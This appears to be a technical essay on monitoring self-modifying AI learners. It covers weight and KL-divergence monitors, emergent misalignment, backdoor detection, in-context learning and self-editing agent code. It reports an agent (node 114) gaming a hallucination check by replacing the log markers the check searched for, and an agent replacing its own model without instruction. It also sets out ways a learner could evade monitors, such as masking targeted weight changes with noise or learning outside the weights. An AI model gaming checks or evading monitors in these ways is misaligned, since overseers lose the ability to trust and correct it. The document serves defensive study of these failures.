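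A monitor that ignored all these changes would lose some information useful for predicting a learner's later behaviour, because networks that compute the same function can learn differently. In the rescaled example, the output weight is a tenth of its former size and its gradient is ten times as large. After one step of gradient descent at the same learning rate, the proportional change in the weight is therefore a hundred times as large as before. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that, in practice, large gradients after rescaling could push the weights out of the region where the function stayed the same.

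### Behaviour that settles while the neurons change

Ordinary training also keeps changing a network after its behaviour has settled. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, through two trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. Wilam studied 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for" or a built-in function, and defined each element's carriers as the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly when the element appears in its proper role.

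For 16 of the pieces, the grammar determines some of the tokens that follow, so Wilam could use the loss on those tokens to measure how well the model had learned them. That loss reached its lowest level within the first 4% of training, but the carriers of all 169 pieces were still changing at the last checkpoint. To check that the method could have found a set of neurons that stopped changing, Wilam inserted artificial examples into the data. The method detected 99% of those that settled abruptly but missed those that settled gradually late in training.

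The model depended on its carriers. Removing the current carriers raised the loss more than removing a random set of the same size, and the difference grew from 0.06 to 0.40 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) during training. But by the end, Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the carriers from the 4% point from that of removing random neurons. Only 14% of that old set still belonged to the current one.

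The turnover was somewhat constrained. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% returned to it later, compared with 17% of similar neurons, which suggests the model drew on a lasting pool. In the one layer where Wilam measured the weights, they moved 0.30 to 0.67 times as far as they would have in a free random walk, and their movement became more confined as training went on.

This evidence comes from one model in its initial training, and the change slowed when the learning rate fell in a later branch. Still, it suggests that thresholds on weights or individual neurons can mislead, because a network may normally keep changing steadily while its measured behaviour is stable. Which neurons are important also changes over time, so a monitor built around the neurons that mattered early on may end up tracking ones that matter no more than any others.

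### KL divergence on probe inputs

The obvious alternative is to measure the outputs. The designer chooses a set of probe inputs, stores the probabilities that the starting model $\pi_0$ gives on them, and at each checkpoint computes the average KL divergence to the current model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x))\big]$$

Rescaling a layer or replacing one set of neurons with an equivalent set leaves this number at zero.

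Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared KL divergence with weight distance as a predictor of forgetting. They trained a small network to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic fit on KL divergence, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across runs. Quadratic fits on three measures of weight change explained 34%, 58% and 58%. One of the measures at 58% weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. Some runs changed the weights a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after only a small change.

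The result is useful because a designer can compute the KL divergence from new-task data they already have, without examples of the old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels for the digit task would minimise the KL divergence while still giving perfect accuracy. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, which supports the idea that the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is not a coincidence. They acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism.

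In language models the relationship was looser, with KL divergence accounting for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across several models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit would account for about 27% of the variation.

In Hoy and colleagues' runs, the median KL divergence on Countdown problems after training on Countdown was 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, so GRPO had moved further on this measure. Both methods had lost half a point on MMLU. On chemistry questions, which neither had trained on yet, the medians were 0.137 for ES and 0.012 for GRPO, and ES was the method that later lost general knowledge. Probes outside the current task therefore gave better warning in this case, but they were erratic. Training on chemistry with GRPO shifted the model's answers to reading questions by 0.03 in one run and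 4.43 in another that differed only in its random seed, so a designer who set a threshold from two or three benign runs would probably set it badly.

Like an anchor's reference data, probes cover only the inputs that someone chose. If a new behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 prompts misses it 37% of the time. If the sample does include one such prompt, with a KL divergence of 5, the average rises by only 0.005, so the monitor should record the largest value as well as the average. Random sampling does not help detect a behaviour that depends on a rare phrase. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which several remedies for harmful behaviour, including further training on harmless data, hid the behaviour from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training material.

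### Emergent misalignment from a rank-one change

KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. A model that learns to solve more puzzles and a model that learns to give dangerous advice can move by the same amount. The best-studied case of a harmful change is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, finetuned models to write insecure computer code and found a range of worrying behaviours unrelated to code. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the effect appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from GPT-4.1.

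Very simple weight changes can produce it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way of finetuning a model that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each of them. At rank one, the added matrix is $b\,a^{\top}$, and for an input $x$ it contributes

$$(b\,a^{\top})\,x=(a\cdot x)\,b$$

to the output, which is a single number times a fixed direction $b$. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights by training rank-one additions in just nine layers on bad medical advice. They also found a single direction in the model's activations that separated its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. The survey reports that adding this direction to the original model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and that removing it from the finetuned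 model removed the misalignment.

A limit on rank would allow these changes, but a limit on size might rule them out. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a version of the phenomenon with one rank-one addition and a scaling factor of 256, so a change of the lowest possible rank can still be large. In a comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about the datasets used in this research, a reader disputes how broad the misalignment is, arguing that the bad behaviour mostly stays within open-ended requests for advice.

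### Watching the direction of drift

If harmful training tends to push a model in recognisable directions, a monitor can detect movement along them. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor around seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

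For each trait, they gave the starting model instructions that expressed it, such as being safe and responsible, and instructions that contradicted it, such as having no safety constraints. They combined both kinds with 30 ordinary questions and recorded the activations in one layer. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds gave a direction for the trait, as in the edit that Selfwrite's instructions suggest. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each of the seven directions.

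Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model on earlier finetuning runs to predict the share of misaligned answers from these numbers. The alarm goes off when the prediction exceeds 6%. They tested it on 468 checkpoints of four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, finetuned on new datasets. In 217 of the checkpoints, more than 6% of answers were actually misaligned. For comparison, they also tried several other inputs to the statistical model.

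| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the main axis of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Norm of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Norm of the weight change, whole model | 50.2% | 16.7% |

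The norm of the whole weight change missed half of the dangerous checkpoints and still gave eight times as many false alarms as the trait directions. Measuring the norm in each layer helped considerably. The choice of directions also mattered. Directions for seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

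The 2.0% false alarm rate comes from five of 251 checkpoints. All five were in runs that later became dangerous, so they might count as early warnings. But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm in four before misalignment passed 6%, in 16 at the same checkpoint, and in four afterwards. The monitor takes little compute and can help decide when to run a behavioural test, but a designer who wants to prevent harm would still have to restore an earlier checkpoint.

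Nghiem and colleagues also checked that the monitor was not just responding to training in general. They finetuned each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones, and in Qwen 65%. Even so, the monitor missed only 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. A threshold on the size of the drift would have had a much smaller margin for separating the two.

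The monitor works much less well outside its calibration conditions. It missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights instead of using LoRA. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed all of them, though recalibration on that model reduced this to 16.4%. It failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not fix this. It also needed enough examples of harm in its calibration data. With three datasets of harmful advice removed from the calibration, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints, and removing the extreme sports data raised this to 68.0%.

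These limits are serious for a self-modifying learner, which may change the way it trains and whose current state may be the result of many earlier edits. The seven directions come from the starting model, so they lose their meaning if later edits change how the learner represents honesty or any other trait. The monitor also covers only the traits someone thought to include. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it against hidden triggers or against models that recognise when they are under evaluation.

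### Finding the directions in the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the directions from the weight change itself, so they don't have to name traits in advance. They apply a singular value decomposition to the difference between the current and starting weights and keep the 20 strongest output directions for each of two matrices in every layer. While the model is in use, their program compares the model's activations with each direction and records the highest and lowest similarity so far. It flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range.

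Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which are trained to obey harmful requests whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary traffic. In the ninth it flagged only 66.67%, which they think is because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic they used to set the ranges. On three models trained to forget certain topics, the method flagged 91.00%, 36.21% and 95.42% of the responses about those topics.

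The record widens after every alarm, so the operator has to act on the first alarm because the same trigger may pass unnoticed the second time. The method also needs a lot of ordinary traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan show that with $t$ directions and $n$ inputs, the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs, although the actual rate may fall faster.

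An operator can also audit a model before deployment by looking at the inputs that match each direction most strongly. Zhong and Raghunathan did this and noticed that Qwen 2.5 had many directions related to emoji. In a follow-up test, it used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 6% for Llama. But an audit can only find behaviour that appears in the sample. If no prompt in the sample contains a behaviour's trigger, the operator may see that a direction changed strongly without learning what it does.

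A learner could get around this method by making a targeted, GRPO-like change and covering it with random, ES-like noise. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the ES changes were spread so evenly that the strongest direction in a typical matrix held only about 1/1,100 of the squared norm, so the strongest 20 held at most 1.8%. If both methods spread their changes over the matrices in similar proportions, that strongest direction was still about 20 times as strong as the strongest direction in the GRPO changes. The noise would therefore fill the list of monitored directions, and after one task it had lowered the model's MMLU score by only half a point. An operator who relies on this method has a reason to forbid noisy updates, even when they do no visible harm.

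## Learning and change outside the protected weights

A learner can hide a change to its weights under random noise, but it can also learn without changing them. If what it learns is stored in its activations, its notes or the code around it, the weight distance and path length stay at zero, so the update cap and the anchor have no effect. A frozen objective still applies, because it scores behaviour whatever the source, but only if the changed system is scored.

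In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues sort self-modifying systems by the layer that changes: the prompt and other context, memory and skills, the weights, or the surrounding code. A limit on changes to the weights does not restrict changes to the other three layers.

### Learning in activations

A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state consists of activations, so it changes with every input while the weights stay the same. A single unit can already learn something. Suppose its state $h$ estimates how much a slot machine pays, and two fixed weights, 0.9 and 0.1, combine $h$ with the latest payout $r$:

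$$h_{t+1}=0.9\,h_t+0.1\,r_t=h_t+0.1\,(r_t-h_t)$$

The right-hand form is a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. Adjusting the two weights during training therefore determines how the unit will learn later, once the weights are fixed.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) let networks find such rules through training. In each episode, a network with 48 hidden units chose 100 times between two slot machines with unknown odds. Its inputs were its last choice, the last payout and the trial number. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes, each with new machines, to raise the total payout. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on machines not used in training.

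The frozen network lost less through bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed strategies, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal benchmark. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration would do worse. Removing the payout from the inputs reduced performance to chance, which confirms that the network had been learning from its payouts.

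Wang and colleagues stress that the learning rule inside a network can differ from the one that trained it, including in its learning rate and exploration strategy. The inner rule also depends on the training tasks. For example, if a network trains on pairs of slot machines where one machine's odds are always the reverse of the other's, it can learn to draw conclusions about both from a single pull. Knowing the training algorithm and confirming that the weights are frozen is therefore not enough to predict how the system will respond to experience.

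Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave a network several attempts at each problem, keeping its hidden state between attempts and clearing it when the problem changed. They trained the weights with a method that limits how far each update can shift the network's behaviour, but that limit didn't restrict what the network later learned in its hidden state. On problems with 10 slot machines and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when trained on examples of that strategy, so the hidden state could hold a better rule than the original training had found.

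### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Transformers don't have a recurrent state of this kind, but their attention layers can reread everything in the current input. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that such a layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its input.

Suppose the input contains two examples of a rule $y=wx$, $(1,\,2)$ and $(2,\,4)$, followed by a query $x_q=3$. An ordinary learner could start at $w=0$ and take one gradient descent step on the loss $\frac12\sum_i(y_i-wx_i)^2$. The gradient at $w=0$ is $-(1\times2+2\times4)=-10$, so a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.2 gives $w=2$ and an answer of 6.

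An attention layer without the usual softmax reaches the same answer by another route. It multiplies the query by each example's input to see how well they match, and then adds up the examples' answers in proportion:

$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x_q\;=\;\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_q)$$

The left side takes the gradient step and then applies the new weight. The right side is the attention layer's calculation, $0.2\times(2\times3+4\times6)=6$. If the examples change to $(1,\,-1)$ and $(2,\,-2)$, the same layer outputs $-3$. Its own weights stay fixed, and it never stores the learned value of $w$. More layers can perform more gradient steps.

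Attention layers and Irie's self-referential matrix both learn associations between inputs and answers from what they have just seen. The matrix stores these associations in an array that its designers call weights, while attention computes them from stored activations. A limit that mentions only weights would therefore cover the matrix but not the attention layer.

It is less clear how well this construction describes large language models. It shows that some set of weights produces a gradient step, but gives no reason to think training on ordinary text would find them. It leaves out the softmax and needs an earlier layer to bring each example's input and answer together in one position. It also adds the examples up, so their order can't matter, whereas a language model's answer can depend on the order of the examples in its prompt.

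Zhang and colleagues report in their 2026 review that researchers still disagree about whether improvement during use reflects new strategies or only draws out abilities the model already had. They also cite evidence that language models learn poorly from their own feedback. Repeated self-revision stops helping after a few rounds, and without outside information it often makes the reasoning worse. Given these findings, a model can probably learn only a limited amount on its own within one conversation. The findings matter less when the input contains real feedback, as it did for the networks playing slot machines.

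### A frozen model with changing code

Code persists after a run ends, unlike activations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents built around a frozen language model. Each agent is a Python program that instructs the model, gives it tools and handles its output. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, an agent from the archive examined logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code.

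The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that the search selected partly for luck, as Selfwrite's gate probably did. The weight distance was exactly zero throughout.

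Most of the useful changes were ordinary software improvements. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing an exact piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best one. The researchers ran the same code with other models to see whether these gains depended on the original model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting code solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. Much of what the system had learned was therefore in the code, which could be used with a different model.

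Unlike Selfwrite's gate, the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also accepts agents that score worse than their parents. Two of the final SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a gate that accepted only improvements would have blocked this line of descent.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like a command and its output without running anything. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, describes a case where the model wrote a fake log of successful software tests. The log became part of the model's input, and the model later relied on it as evidence that its code worked.

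The researchers asked the system to fix this fault. They ran each new agent on three programming tasks and gave it a score from 0 to 2. An agent earned up to one point for having no invented tool use, and could earn a second for using tools in every call to the model. To make inventions detectable, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a log. The agents couldn't see the function that searched for the markers, and they were instructed not to change them.

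One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried remedies such as deleting invented output when no tool had run. Another agent, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, which left the check with nothing to find but didn't solve the problem.

The agent tampered with the scorer's inputs. Hiding or locking the checking function couldn't prevent this, because the agent's own code produced the evidence it checked. A separate program that recorded each tool call would have prevented it, if the agent couldn't edit that program. The researchers discovered the tampering because the archive kept every change to the code.

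### Rewriting the part that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed prompt written by people turns the test results into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. Its program contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The language model, the test data, the scoring and the number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing which agents to modify next is also fixed in the main experiments.

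The reported results are medians of five runs per method. On test papers not used in the search, accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710. The initial score was 0 because the answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early improvement came only from learning to format them correctly.

A transfer experiment shows more clearly that the evolved code had become much better at producing improvements, although the learning rule for the model's weights was never used. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot design and had them produce graders for olympiad mathematics. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to improve a task agent. When they transferred both the meta agent and the task agent, the best new grader scored 0.630 higher than the starting one. The gain was 0.620 when they transferred only the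 meta agent, 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent, and zero when they transferred neither.

The agents had also built a record of past scores and a memory that later generations could read. According to one stored note, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths. When evolution continued for 200 iterations, agents that started from transferred code reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

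In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a coding agent and the reviewer that helps score it share code. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the best coder solved 82.1% of the test tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. In that run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer both used. Because an edit to the coder usually also changed a possible future reviewer, the fixed test for new reviewers is especially important.

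Some systems change their own code while running, rather than between generations. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works. A monitor that compares saved files before and after a run could miss such changes.

### Replacement by a successor

A system can also train or choose another model and hand its work over to it. The original weights don't change, so a monitor attached to them still shows a distance of zero, even though the original model is no longer in use. If the successor has a different architecture, the distance between the two models isn't defined, because their weights don't correspond. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a September 2026 test in which an agent replaced the model it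 ran on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that later versions could rewrite their training scripts and train new models, but it leaves this for future work because of the cost and complexity. Its transfer results show why an operator has to test a replacement model together with the code around it. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the starting code's score from 20.0% to 19.0% but raised the evolved code's score from 50.0% to 59.5%. An operator who had tested the new model only with the starting code would have expected almost no change.

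A chain of successors can drift just as an anchor that follows the learner can. Training each model on the previous one's output also risks model collapse, in which later generations lose the variety of the original data. The operator should therefore compare every successor with the original system. If the models use the same set of tokens, the operator can compare them by KL divergence on stored probes, even across architectures. Otherwise, the operator has to compare complete answers or task scores.

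### Resetting, versioning and capping each store

The list of writable components needs a separate entry for every place where learning can accumulate. For each place, the designer decides whether to reset, version or cap what accumulates there, and assigns that job to something the learner can't write to.

| Where learning accumulates | Possible limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state and context | Clear it after each task, or cap the length of the input | The system has to relearn what it lost |
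| Notes and other memory | Keep dated versions and restore an earlier one if necessary | Useful lessons disappear along with harmful ones |
| Agent code on disk | Record every change and run only approved versions | Each improvement waits for a review |
| Code changed in memory | Restart from approved files after each task | The agent loses tools that it built during the task |
| Choice of model | Load only models on an approved list | Each replacement needs a test of the whole system |

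Results from Duan and colleagues can be used to estimate how much reward is lost to resets. With 10 slot machines, their network earned 6.7 in 10 pulls and 83.5 in 100. Clearing the hidden state after every 10 pulls would therefore give about 67 over 100 pulls. Random choice earns 49.9, so the resets would remove about half of the benefit of learning. Resetting every 100 pulls would remove only 8% of the benefit over 500 pulls, lowering the total from 432.5 to about 417.5. These estimates assume a network trained for each interval, but they suggest basing the reset interval on how long the system needs to learn a task.

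A reset can also be selective. When the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator, it deletes only the scores that depended on the old one. It then rescores old agents only when the search returns to them. Replacements also become less frequent as the run goes on. If the number of evaluations grows by a factor $\rho$ between one possible replacement and the next, the rescoring over $B$ evaluations is at most

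$$\frac{\rho B}{\rho-1}$$

For $B=1{,}000$ and $\rho=2$, this is 2,000 scores, whereas rescoring everything after each evaluation would take about 500,000. A designer could treat notes the same way by labelling each note with the agent version that wrote it and deleting the notes of any version that later fails a check. The agent must not be able to change the labels.

Keeping old versions lets people find and undo a bad change, as the discovery of node 114 shows, but it doesn't prevent the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, or roughly six a day, few enough for a person to review. A faster system would need an automatic check or a limit on the number of new versions. Restoring old code can't undo anything the agent has already done outside its sandbox.

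A cap on size is weakest for notes and code, because a one-line instruction to skip a test takes up no more room than a harmless reminder.

The designer can also freeze a store completely. When Zhang and colleagues kept the initial meta agent fixed for a whole run, the best agents scored 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robot design, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 when the meta agent could change. But when they froze only the instruction step, after people had adapted it to the two tasks, the scores were 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly different from those of the fully editable system. The main drawback of freezing a small, well-designed part may therefore be the human effort required rather than lower performance.

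These limits depend on covering every store that could hold the same information. Clearing an agent's context achieves little if the agent saves a summary beforehand and reads it back afterwards. For the same reason, behavioural probes have to run through the whole system, with its current notes, tools and code loaded. Probes sent directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen model would have shown no change at any of the 80 iterations.

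### Selection and deliberate planning

When people say that a learner "routed around" a constraint, they may mean either that selection favored a change the constraint didn't cover or that the learner worked out how the constraint operated and planned a way past it. Selection requires only variation, a score and something the constraint leaves free to change.

Suppose that one edit in 200 happens to disable a check and earns a higher score as a result. The chance that a run of 150 edits includes at least one of these is

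$$1-0.995^{150}\approx53\%$$

In the main Hyperagents experiments, an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on how its score compares with the average of the top three, so the search is as likely to build on a false gain as on a real gain of the same size. A score 0.2 above that average gets 7.4 times the weight of a score 0.2 below it, before an adjustment that favours agents with fewer descendants.

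There is good evidence for selection in self-editing systems. In Self-WSP, a fixed loop found useful edits even when a random program proposed them, and the model's explanations of its own edits were often wrong. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang and colleagues describe a fading response to correction that would also require no intention to resist. They present it as a theoretical risk that nobody has confirmed in a deployed system.

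Node 114 is harder to classify. The search rewarded its edit, but the edit was written by a language model that had been told to leave the markers alone. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which could describe ordinary tidying. But *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that agents evaded the check more often when they could read the checking function. Blind variation would have produced evasions equally often in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model used its knowledge of the check. The paper doesn't give the size of the difference. Aiming an edit at a known scoring function also falls short of planning to escape oversight. The invented test log looks more like an error than a deception, since the model itself later relied on it.

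Self-editing agents make plans to raise their scores. One note from Hyperagents sets a target of 62% to 64% accuracy on paper review and lists the changes meant to achieve it. There is much less evidence that such agents plan against safety limits. Darwin Gödel Machine reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it generated. That is weak evidence about more capable models, since in Fan and colleagues' experiments only the largest of four models edited its own weights successfully.

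An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the same loop with the constraint visible to the model, with it hidden, and with random edits in place of the model's. If evasions are just as common with random edits, selection is enough to explain them. If they become more common when the model can read the constraint, they depend on what the model knows, and a designer can reduce them by keeping the constraint secret. Secrecy does less to prevent evasions that come from selection, because the search still receives the score. Node 114, for example, got its perfect score without access to the check.
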